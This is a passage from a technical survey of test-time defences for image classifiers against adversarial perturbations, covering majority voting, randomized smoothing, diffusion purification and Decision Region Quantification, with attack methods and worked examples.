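# Test-time defences that classify an input by the robustness of nearby decision regions

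## Classifiers, decision regions and defences applied at test time

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "airplane". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose numerical weights are learned from many labelled images. A small change to an image, even one a person would hardly notice, can make such a network return a wrong label. Most remedies alter the training, but a test-time defence leaves the trained network unchanged and adds computation when classifying an image.

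One family of these defences examines images close to the input, measures how robust each candidate class is there, and returns the most robust one, which may differ from the network's original prediction. Schwinn, Bungert and colleagues (2022) proposed the most developed of these defences, Decision Region Quantification (DRQ), in *Improving Robustness against Real-World and Worst-Case Distribution Shifts through Decision Region Quantification*.

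### From image to label

To a network, an image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. For each class i the network computes a raw score z_i, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

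The value p_i is the network's confidence in class i. If three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their confidences are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the classifier returns the first class's label. The term "confidence" can mislead, because a network can assign 99% confidence to a wrong label.

The decision region of a class is the set of all possible inputs that receive its label, including images that look like static. Schwinn and colleagues write the region of class i as M_i = {x : F(x) = i}, where F(x) is the label of input x. A region can consist of several separate pieces. The region for "truck", for example, might have one large piece and many small ones, each surrounded by images that the network labels as something else. The local decision region of an input is the connected piece that contains it, which is roughly everything that can be reached from that input by gradual changes without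 the label ever switching. DRQ is based on the idea that a misclassified image may lie in a small piece of the wrong class's region, surrounded by the region of the correct class.

### What counts as nearby

The l-infinity and l2 distances both summarise the differences between corresponding values in two images. The l-infinity distance is the largest single difference, ignoring sign. The l2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For example, if an image has only three values and a perturbation changes them by 0.03, −0.04 and 0, the l-infinity distance between the original and perturbed images is 0.04 and the l2 distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

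A ball of radius ε around an image contains every image within distance ε of it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, set the radii that most of the field uses. For small images, these are 8/255 in l-infinity (eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness) and 0.5 in l2. For ImageNet's larger images, the l-infinity radius is 4/255.

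The two balls have very different shapes. Shifting all 3,072 values of a small image by 8/255 stays inside the l-infinity ball but produces an l2 distance of about 1.74, far outside the l2 ball. Changing one value by 0.5 stays inside the l2 ball but falls far outside the l-infinity ball. A defence that works in one norm may therefore do little in the other. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that neither ball describes what a real attacker would do. They argue for using them anyway because the problem is well defined, and because a classifier that fails inside these balls will almost certainly fail against more realistic threats too.

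### Adversarial examples and how to find them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible perturbation, chosen to maximise a network's error, could make the network misclassify an image. The same perturbation could also make another network, trained on a different subset of the data, misclassify the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described adversarial examples as inputs that a network misclassifies with high confidence after small but intentionally worst-case perturbations. An adversarial example is targeted if it has to receive a particular wrong label picked by the attacker, and untargeted if any wrong label is enough.

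The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy, L(x, y) = −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Low confidence in y means a high loss. For the l-infinity ball, the untargeted search runs like this:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point in the ball around it.
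2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which each value should move to raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in its direction.
4. If a value has ended up more than ε from where it began, clip it back to the edge of the ball (this is the projection), and keep it between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The targeted search replaces y with the chosen class and takes steps that decrease the loss instead of increasing it. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of a confidence, untargeted PGD searches for the point in the ball where confidence in a class is lowest, and targeted PGD searches for the point where it is highest. DRQ uses both searches for defence.

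PGD is a local search, so it may miss the worst point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. This was somewhat optimistic, as *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows. It traces failures of PGD to the fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to nothing when confidence is close to 100%. On one published network the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no label, restored the gradient and revealed that the network was much less robust than it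 had appeared.

### Adversarial training

The best-known way to get a robust network is to train it on the output of such a search. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the weights, δ a perturbation inside the ball, and E the average over images and labels. In practice, for each batch of training images, one runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights using the perturbed images and their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes several times as much computation as usual.

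Adversarial training also lowers accuracy. Their wide network classified 95.2% of unmodified test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. One-step perturbations take less computation to find, but networks trained on them at this radius learned to handle only those perturbations and had no robustness against PGD. A test-time defence can be added to an adversarially trained network as easily as to an ordinary one, and the choice of base classifier matters a great deal.

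### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the test images

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is ideally the share that it gets right under every perturbation in the ball. Nobody can compute that for a network of useful size; the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images that the classifier still gets right. Croce and colleagues stress that this gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors.

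AutoAttack, the ensemble that Croce and Hein built, has become the usual yardstick. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss;
- the same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square, a random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) had already recommended taking the worst case for each image. If one attack breaks half of the images and another breaks the other half, robust accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but zero under both. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all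 but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They present it as a minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest attack possible. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 robust models from the leaderboard, and the most robust one on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy.

Blur, noise, rotation and other natural shifts call for a different measurement. Nobody is choosing them to cause errors, so researchers simply average accuracy over the altered images. The collections that recur in this literature are these:

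- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes.
- CIFAR-100: images of the same size in a hundred classes.
- ImageNet: larger photographs in 1,000 classes, typically fed to the network at 224 by 224 pixels.
- CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C: corrupted copies of the originals, with noise, blur, weather effects and the like at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs that people classify correctly and networks tend to get wrong.
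- ImageNet-R: ImageNet classes rendered as art, cartoons or graffiti.

### What a defence can change at test time

A defence can intervene in three places. It can alter the image before it reaches the network. It can alter the network's weights or its activations (the intermediate values the network computes for a given image). Or it can change only the rule that turns the network's outputs into a label.

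In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) distinguish static defences from adaptive ones. A static defence keeps inputs and weights fixed at inference, as a plain adversarially trained network does. An adaptive test-time defence carries out some optimisation for each input. (An adaptive attack, discussed below, is a different concept.) The paper divides adaptive defences into input purification, which tries to clean the image before classifying it, and model adaptation, which adjusts weights, activations or internal statistics. It also records whether each defence uses an iterative algorithm, an auxiliary network, randomness or a store of additional images.

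Methods that compare nearby regions do not quite fit this scheme. DRQ optimises for every input, so it is an adaptive test-time defence in the general sense, and it needs no auxiliary network or extra images. It finds a nearby point for each class, tests how stable the confidence is around that point, and compares the results. It therefore replaces the decision rule, rather than changing the weights or producing one cleaned image for the network to label. Croce and colleagues do not list DRQ, but input purification is the closer of their two categories because DRQ optimises only images. A majority vote over randomly chosen neighbours also changes only the decision rule, but it optimises nothing, and Croce and colleagues left purely random defences out of their study.

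### Who is attacking, and what they know

Any measure of robust accuracy assumes an attacker. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who propose a defence to state the attacker's goal, the changes the attacker may make, and what the attacker knows. Most problems with test-time defences concern the attacker's knowledge.

An oblivious attack targets the base classifier as if it had no defence. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call this kind of attacker a zero-knowledge adversary. A transfer attack computes a perturbation on one model and submits the perturbed input to another, relying on the fact that adversarial examples for one model often fool others. An oblivious attack on a test-time defence is therefore a transfer attack from the base classifier to the defended one, although a transfer attacker may also know all about the defence and choose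 a source model to suit it.

Black-box attackers have no access to the classifier's weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) distinguishes score-based attacks, decision-based attacks and attacks that use a substitute model. A score-based attacker sees the confidences returned for each query, while a decision-based attacker sees only the label. An attacker with some of the training data can train a substitute and run gradient attacks on it.

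An adaptive white-box attacker knows the model's weights and exactly how the defence works, and designs the attack around that defence. Carlini and colleagues insist on this standard, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. A defence may keep secret the random numbers it draws afresh for each input, but not its algorithm.

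Adaptive attacks take effort to design because a defence can make the gradients that PGD needs unusable without removing the adversarial examples. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes two standard techniques for handling this. If a component has no usable gradient, the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients (backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA). The attacker can handle a random defence by averaging gradients over many draws (expectation over transformation, or EoT).

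A network's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images. Its accuracy was 86.0% under PGD perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained copy, and 64.2% when the copy was also adversarially trained. Attacks on the network's own weights reduced accuracy further, to 56.1% with a one-step attack and 45.8% with 20 steps of PGD.

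Test-time defences are even more exposed to this problem. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined Mixup Inference, which blends each input with randomly chosen other images and averages the logits. On CIFAR-10, the defended model had 63.4% accuracy against an oblivious attack and roughly 57% against the adaptive attack used by the team that proposed the defence. When the attack computed gradients through the blending step, accuracy fell to 43.9%. The base classifier had 42.5% with no defence, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from using attacks that did not target the full defended model.

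Croce and colleagues keep randomised classifiers off the RobustBench leaderboard, along with classifiers that run an optimisation loop at inference, on the ground that no standard attack evaluates them reliably. The first exclusion covers voting over random neighbours and the second covers DRQ. The robust accuracy measured for either method therefore depends on an attack designed specifically for it.

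## Majority vote over random points near the input

The simplest way to use an input's surroundings is to classify many random points near it and return the most common label. Cao and Gong (2017) proposed this in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, after a measurement on MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They took one image of a 0 and perturbed it towards each of the other nine digits, using three versions of an attack by Carlini and Wagner. They then drew 10,000 random points from a small hypercube around each adversarial image and classified them with the network. For most of the adversarial images, the network gave the majority of the points the true label, 0. It also gave that label to almost all of the points around the original image.

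The design of the Carlini-Wagner attack accounts for much of this. The attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty proportional to how far the target class's logit is below the highest other logit. Once the target class is ahead, the penalty stops falling and the attack can only improve by shrinking the perturbation. The resulting image is therefore just inside the wrong region, and a random step will often land back in the right one.

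### The algorithm and its one parameter

To classify an input x, Cao and Gong do the following:

1. Draw m points at random from the hypercube around x, in which each value may differ from the original by at most r (and must stay between 0 and 1).
2. Run the base classifier on each point.
3. Return the label that occurs most often.

Cao and Gong used m = 1,000. The vote estimates which class's decision region fills the largest share of the cube. They call r the cube's length, but each side is 2r long. In the previous section's terms, the cube is an l-infinity ball of radius r.

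If r is too small, the cube around an adversarial image doesn't reach the correct region, and if r is too large, the cube around a clean image extends into wrong ones. Cao and Gong start at zero and raise r in steps of 0.01, measuring the vote's accuracy on 5,000 clean validation images each time. They keep the largest r at which the vote is still at least as accurate as the base classifier. They use no adversarial images for this, since a defender may not know what the attacker will send. The procedure gave r = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. With the vote, accuracy on clean test images was 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10, the same as without it.

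Against the attack that had inspired it, the defence looked very strong. Targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks always fooled the base classifier, but they fooled the vote less than 20% of the time on MNIST and less than 7% on CIFAR-10. Other attacks did better, as these success rates against the vote show. (The l0 version of the attack limits how many values change, whatever the size of each change.)

| Attack, computed on the base classifier | MNIST, targeted | MNIST, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted |
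|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, l0 | 19.1% | 95% | 6.3% | 41% |
| Carlini-Wagner, l2 | 0.2% | 19% | 2.6% | 16% |
| Carlini-Wagner, l-infinity | 0.1% | 12% | 2.7% | 17% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.1% | 18% | 29% | 85% |
| One-step gradient sign | 11% | 80% | 50% | 100% |

The untargeted version of the iterative gradient-sign attack, a close relative of PGD, defeated the vote on 85% of the CIFAR-10 images. The successful perturbations averaged 0.006 in l-infinity, about a fifth of the usual radius of 8/255. Cruder attacks tend to do better against the vote because they overshoot the decision boundary.

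Cao and Gong assume the attacker knows the weights, r and m. But a majority vote has no gradient, so all of their attacks compute a perturbation on the base classifier and then try it on the vote. Their adapted attack enlarges a finished Carlini-Wagner perturbation. Its success rate peaked at 64% on MNIST, at twice the original size, and at 85% on CIFAR-10, at 2.8 times the original size. Enlarging the perturbation further lowered the success rate, because the image moved out of the target class and into another class.

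Attacks exceeded those peaks even in Cao and Gong's own experiments. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a high-confidence setting, which requires the target logit to lead by a margin. With it, the targeted l2 attack reached 100% success on both datasets, but needed about 70% more noise on MNIST and 100% more on CIFAR-10. Cao and Gong reply, fairly, that a person would no longer read some of the resulting MNIST digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, however, the smallest successful perturbation they found for each image had an average l2 size of 0.26, about half the standard radius of 0.5.

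### OptMargin: adversarial images with the wrong surroundings

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, built an attack for the vote itself. OptMargin replaces the vote, which has no gradient, with a small stand-in that does. The attacker fixes 20 offsets v_1 to v_20. Nineteen are random, mutually perpendicular and of equal length, and the last is zero. The attack then looks for an image x′ that the base classifier gets wrong at all 20 offset positions:

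minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σ_i max(0, z_y(x′ + v_i) − max_{j≠y} z_j(x′ + v_i))

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class y, and c sets the balance between the two terms. Each term in the sum is positive while the correct class has the highest logit at that position and drops to zero once another class matches it. If the network is wrong at 19 well-spread points, it will probably also be wrong at most points between them, which are the points the vote samples.

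He et al. tested this on 100 images from each dataset, using the values of r that Cao and Gong had reported and a vote over 100 points. The vote classified 95% of untargeted Carlini-Wagner images correctly on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. For OptMargin images, its accuracy was 1% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. Using an adversarially trained base classifier raised accuracy on OptMargin images to only 10% on MNIST and left it at 5% on CIFAR-10. In a preliminary trial on 450 ImageNet images, too few to cover all 1,000 classes, the vote's accuracy was 64% on Carlini-Wagner images and 16% on OptMargin images.

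The attack does not need much extra noise. Its perturbations were about 2.2 times as large as ordinary adversarial perturbations on MNIST and 1.4 times as large on CIFAR-10, where their l2 norm was roughly 0.25. The attack is slow, taking up to eight minutes per image, but the attacker can approximate the defender's 100-point vote with only 20 points.

Cao and Gong assumed that the region around an adversarial image mostly belongs to the true class. This holds for attacks that stop at the boundary, but attackers need not stop there, and OptMargin is a counterexample. It does not refute their other assumption, that clean images are surrounded by their own class.

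The vote can fail even against attacks that weren't designed to defeat it. He and colleagues also ran the one-step gradient-sign attack on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 8/255. The base classifier got 17% of the attacked images right, and the vote got 16%. A cube with r = 0.02 extends about five brightness steps in each direction, while this attack changes pixel values by eight.

He and colleagues could still distinguish OptMargin images from clean ones by looking well beyond the cube. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest change of label in up to 1,568 random directions. OptMargin images had closer boundaries than clean ones in many directions, and a small network trained on such measurements told the two kinds apart with 90.4% accuracy on MNIST. But when they trained this detector on ordinary Carlini-Wagner images, it missed 74% of the OptMargin ones. Collecting the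 measurements took around 70 seconds per image in the slowest case. They left open whether an attacker could also make an image's wider surroundings resemble those of a clean image. This question also matters for DRQ, which searches the neighbourhood with PGD instead of drawing points at random as the vote does.

### Randomized smoothing: a vote with a guarantee

A vote over random points can come with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, mention Cao and Gong's method as a similar technique without guarantees. Their own version draws the points from a Gaussian distribution centred on the input, with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that the base classifier f is most likely to give under this noise:

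g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x + η) = c), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Suppose the most likely class comes up with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then g returns the same class for every input within l2 distance R of x, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so when p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

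The two-class case shows where the formula comes from. When an attacker moves the input, the cloud of noisy points moves with it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, among all classifiers that give class A 90% of the original cloud, one with a flat boundary at right angles to the move loses the most of A's share. With that boundary, a move of length t lowers A's share from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ). In the example, a move of 0.2 lowers it from 90% to about 68% at worst, and only a move of 0.32 or more can lower it to one half, where the majority can flip. The argument doesn't depend on how f works inside. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger one from the two probabilities alone.

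The guarantee covers every attacker who stays within the radius, including one who knows the weights and the full defence. OptMargin does not contradict it, because a vote over a neighbourhood as small as the CIFAR-10 cube can certify only a small radius. Gaussian noise with the same spread as the cube would have a σ of about 0.012. Even if 99.9% of the votes around a clean image agreed, the formula would certify a radius of only about 0.036, and OptMargin's average perturbation was about seven times that.

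The guarantee also depends on the norm. On a 32 by 32 colour image, a guaranteed l2 radius of 0.32 protects against l-infinity perturbations only up to about 1.5/255.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They draw 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh ones to compute a 99.9% confidence lower bound on p_A. They use one minus that bound for p_B. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Certifying a large radius takes many samples even when every vote agrees. A radius of about 1.5σ takes 100 unanimous votes, and 4σ takes on the order of 100,000.

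Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. With 100 copies, predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of the images. An attacker can raise the abstention rate by moving the input to a point where the top two classes are nearly tied.

On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for an l2 radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49%, meaning that it classified 49% of the test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The best certified accuracy was 37% for a radius of 1.0 and 12% for 3.0. Larger radii require more noise, which lowers accuracy. The best classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a standard accuracy of 67%, compared with 44% for the best classifier at 3.0.

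### Noise training, or a denoiser in front

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on images with Gaussian noise at the same σ used in the vote, so their method is not purely a test-time defence. The theorem holds for any f, but a useful radius requires f to recognise heavily noisy images, and ordinary networks do not. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise almost always moves an image far from where it started. With σ = 0.25 on an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the typical noisy copy lies about 97 away in l2, while the radii in question are around 0.5. A training set of clean photographs contains nothing like these copies.

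*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) restored that property by placing a denoiser D, a separate network that removes noise, in front of an unchanged classifier f. The vote then runs over f(D(x + η)), and the certificate applies to the two networks together. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise of a known strength, which the defender added, and does not have to find or remove an adversarial perturbation. Salman and colleagues trained some denoisers to reproduce the clean image and others to preserve the classifier's label for it.

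At an l2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, smoothing an off-the-shelf classifier gave a certified accuracy of 4%. Adding a denoiser raised this to 33%, or to 31% when the defender could only query the classifier. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 52%.

Better denoisers have since closed that gap. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a network trained to generate images by gradually removing noise. Combined with a standard classifier, it reached 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at the same radius, 14 percentage points above the best previous certified result by any method, and neither network needed retraining. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still describes diffusion denoising as state of the art and builds on it. Running every denoising step for each noisy copy would take a lot of computation,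 so a single-shot version removes all the noise in one step, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains.

Collecting the votes still takes the most computation. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with the original procedure takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. To reduce this, it trains a second network to predict the distribution of votes, then corrects the predictions statistically so that the certificates still hold with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sampling of noisy images with a calculation in a much smaller space of class probabilities. It reports stronger certificates than ordinary smoothing with nearly a tenth of the computation per image, without noise training.

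### Averaging features over small translations

A recent relative of the vote gives up both the random points and the counting of labels. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, shift the image by every whole number of pixels up to d in each direction, which makes N = (2d + 1)² copies, or 49 for d = 3. Each copy passes through the network up to a chosen layer, whose output is a grid of features, the intermediate values that describe each part of the picture. They shift each grid back by the opposite amount, so that the same position again refers to the same part of the picture, and average the grids:

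φ̂(x) = (1/N) · Σ_i A_i(φ(g_i(x)))

In this formula, g_i is a shift, φ is the network up to the chosen layer, and A_i is the realignment. The remaining layers then classify the average once.

The idea is that an attacker tunes a perturbation to one exact alignment of pixels. Shifting the image hardly changes what it shows but may change the network's response to the perturbation, so averaging over shifted copies should preserve the picture and cancel part of the attack. If the responses to the perturbation were unrelated across the 49 copies, their average would retain about 14% of their typical strength. Lao and colleagues measured mean correlations between 0.09 and 0.41, depending on the layer, in an ImageNet network under an adaptive attack. If the responses were equal in size, these correlations would leave between about a third and two thirds of the strength.

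Their main test used an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. The base classifier had 46.4% accuracy under 100-step PGD. Averaging raised this to 55.2% against an oblivious attack and to 52.4% against an adaptive attacker who computed gradients through every shifted copy. About two thirds of the gain remained under the adaptive attack, and clean accuracy barely changed. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 49.8% with averaging and 44.1% without, but Lao and colleagues report no adaptive figure for it, so six points is best read as an upper estimate of the gain.

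They also report much larger jumps on networks without adversarial training. One such network went from 0.03% to 65.4% under PGD at the same radius. They give no result for that network against an adaptive attacker, so the jump may only mean that the perturbations transfer badly to the averaged features. They count the resources an attacker needs as part of the defence, since attacking a single ImageNet-sized picture through all the copies took 10.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.35. That is inconvenient for an attacker, but a single modern graphics card can handle it.

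### Votes over purified copies

Some defences that offer no certificate also use diffusion models. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to the input, removes it with a diffusion model and classifies the result, in the hope of removing any adversarial perturbation along with the noise. Because the noise is random, each run produces a slightly different purified copy, and usually only one is classified. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, argue that relying on a single copy is unsafe because an attacker can often resubmit the same image until a copy is misclassified. They propose taking the majority label over several copies.

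They tested the vote against a white-box l-infinity AutoAttack with exact gradients through the whole purification process. On CIFAR-10, at radius 8/255 with ten copies per image, the well-known purifier DiffPure had 39.5% robust accuracy under the vote and 17.2% when a single wrong copy counted as a failure. Its clean accuracy was 91%. A second purifier, GDMP, scored 16.8% and 7.0% on the same two measures. On ImageNet, at radius 4/255 with eight copies, DiffPure scored 29.7% and 12.1% with one of the classifiers. Voting helps, but these comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit, because a defender who purifies once faces one random draw, not the worst of ten.

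How much voting appears to help depends on whether the attacker uses approximate or exact gradients. When Kassis and colleagues attacked the same DiffPure vote with approximate gradients (the BPDA technique described in the previous section), its accuracy was 72.3%, but exact gradients reduced that by almost half.

They then designed an attack to survive the randomness. Ordinary perturbations change neighbouring pixels in unrelated ways, so the purifier's noise easily drowns them out. The new attack passes the image through a chain of smoothing filters, learned separately for each pixel, which spread the changes evenly over whole patches. It limits the distortion with a measure of perceptual similarity instead of a norm. Against this attack, the vote over DiffPure copies had about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with 128 copies per image, and 0% on ImageNet. These figures are not comparable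 with the AutoAttack results because the perturbations do not have to stay within 8/255.

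## How Decision Region Quantification picks a class

DRQ compares how robust the prediction of each class is around the point near the input where the model is most confident in that class. A majority vote instead estimates how much of the input's neighbourhood each class occupies.

### The three steps

Schwinn and colleagues call the steps calibration, exploration and quantification. In their notation, F(x) is the label of input x, f(x) is the network's confidence in that label, and f_i(x) is its confidence in class i. B_p(x; r) is the ball of radius r around x in the l2 or l-infinity norm.

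Calibration sets the search radius ε_p. This is the distance from x to the nearest point that the network assigns to a different class with a confidence of at least c:

(1) ε_p = min { ‖x − x̃‖_p : F(x̃) ≠ F(x), f(x̃) ≥ c }

For networks without adversarial training, Schwinn and colleagues set c to the network's confidence in its original answer. The radius is then just large enough to include a point where the network gives a different answer with equal confidence. For adversarially trained networks, they skip this calculation and use twice the radius of the training perturbations, which is 16/255 in l-infinity for CIFAR-10. On the network they used for tuning, this radius was roughly the average distance to a misclassified point.

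Exploration finds a candidate point for every class i, the point within the search radius that receives label i with the highest confidence:

(2) x̃_i ∈ arg max { f(x̃) : F(x̃) = i, x̃ ∈ B_p(x; ε_p) }

A class drops out if no point in the ball receives its label.

Quantification looks around each candidate point, within the quantification radius α·ε_p, for the lowest confidence in that candidate's class. The class with the highest such worst-case confidence wins:

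(3) F_DRQ(x) = arg max over i of [ min { f_i(x̂) : x̂ ∈ B_p(x̃_i; α·ε_p) } ]

Schwinn and colleagues use α = 0.5. Targeted PGD can carry out the exploration and untargeted PGD the quantification.

Their illustration uses a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, trained on two clouds of points in the plane. A small island of class 2 lies inside the region of class 1. DRQ relabels a point on the island as class 1, and when they apply it to every point in the plane, the island disappears. (A sentence in their text gives class 2 as the point's final label, but the figure's caption gives class 1, which is what the rule implies.)

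### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose that the input is a single number t and that there are two classes. Let the confidence in class 1 be

u(t) = 0.2 + 3|t| for |t| up to 0.2, and
u(t) = 0.8 + 0.1(|t| − 0.2) beyond that.

The confidence in class 0 is 1 − u(t). At the input t = 0, the network returns class 0 with 80% confidence. The two classes tie at |t| = 0.1, so the region of class 0 is a short interval with class 1 on both sides.

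With a search radius of 0.4, the most confident point for class 0 is t = 0 itself. For class 1, it is either t = 0.4 or t = −0.4, which by symmetry both have a confidence of 0.82. Within the quantification radius of 0.2 around t = 0, confidence in class 0 falls as low as 0.2. Within the same distance of t = 0.4, confidence in class 1 never falls below 0.8. Because class 1 has the higher minimum confidence, the label changes from class 0 to class 1.

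A smaller search radius changes the result:

| Search radius | Confidence at the candidate points (class 0, class 1) | Quantification radius | Worst-case confidence, class 0 | Worst-case confidence, class 1 | DRQ's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80, 0.82 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | class 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| 0.15 | 0.80, 0.65 | 0.075 | 0.575 | 0.425 | class 0 |

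The pattern behind these numbers holds for any symmetric dip u that has its lowest point at the input and rises steadily on both sides. Let the search radius be ε. The candidate for class 0 is the input, and the candidate for class 1 is at distance ε. With α = 0.5, the two quantification intervals meet at ε/2, where each class has the lowest confidence within its interval, 1 − u(ε/2) for class 0 and u(ε/2) for class 1. Class 1 wins if u(ε/2) is above one half, so the label flips when the decision boundary is nearer than half the search radius. With a fixed radius, the network's confidence in its original answer does not affect the result, so DRQ would overrule an answer held at 99.9% if the dip were narrow enough.

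Calibration takes that confidence into account by using it to set the radius. The original answer has a confidence of 0.8, and the nearest point with 0.8 for class 1 is at a distance of 0.2, so the calibrated radius is 0.2 and the result is the tie in the table. The tie occurs because confidence in class 1 rises in a straight line from 0.2 to 0.8 and so passes 0.5 exactly halfway. If it rose steeply at first and then levelled off, it would pass 0.5 earlier and the label would flip, whereas if it rose slowly at first, the label would stay. A small calibration error can also decide the label. For example, a radius of 0.21 gives 0.485 for class 0 and 0.515 for class 1.

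An input that is not at the bottom of the dip is easier to relabel with a fixed radius. At t = 0.08 and a search radius of 0.15, the worst-case confidences are 0.575 for class 0 and 0.665 for class 1, so the label flips, although it did not at t = 0. Calibrating the radius reverses this. The network's confidence at t = 0.08 is only 0.56, and the nearest equally confident rival is 0.04 away. Within this small radius, DRQ compares the two sides of one boundary and never reaches the far side of the dip. The worst-case confidences are now 0.62 for class 0 and 0.50 for class 1, so the input keeps the label class 0.

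### Why a nearby boundary is not enough

Many inputs lie close to a single boundary between two wide regions, and DRQ should not change their labels. Let u(t) = 0.45 + t near the input, so that points left of t = 0.05 belong to class 0 and points to the right belong to class 1. The boundary is well within half the search radius of 0.2. If the input were instead in a symmetric dip with boundaries at this distance, its label would flip.

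The candidate for class 0 is at t = −0.2 and has a worst-case confidence of 0.65, while the candidate for class 1 is at t = 0.2 and has a worst-case confidence of 0.55. Class 0 wins here because its candidate could move away from the boundary. In a dip it could not, because moving in either direction leads towards class 1.

This is why DRQ explores the original class as well as its rivals. If it measured the original class around the input itself, class 0 would score only 0.45 in this example and lose. Schwinn and colleagues observed that without this exploration, an attacker could mislead DRQ by adjusting the input's distance to another class's boundary.

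### Three premises

For DRQ to turn a wrong answer into the right one, three premises must hold:

1. Near the input, the wrong class's region is thin or shallow, so confidence in that class soon collapses or is never high.
2. The correct class has a more robust region within the search radius.
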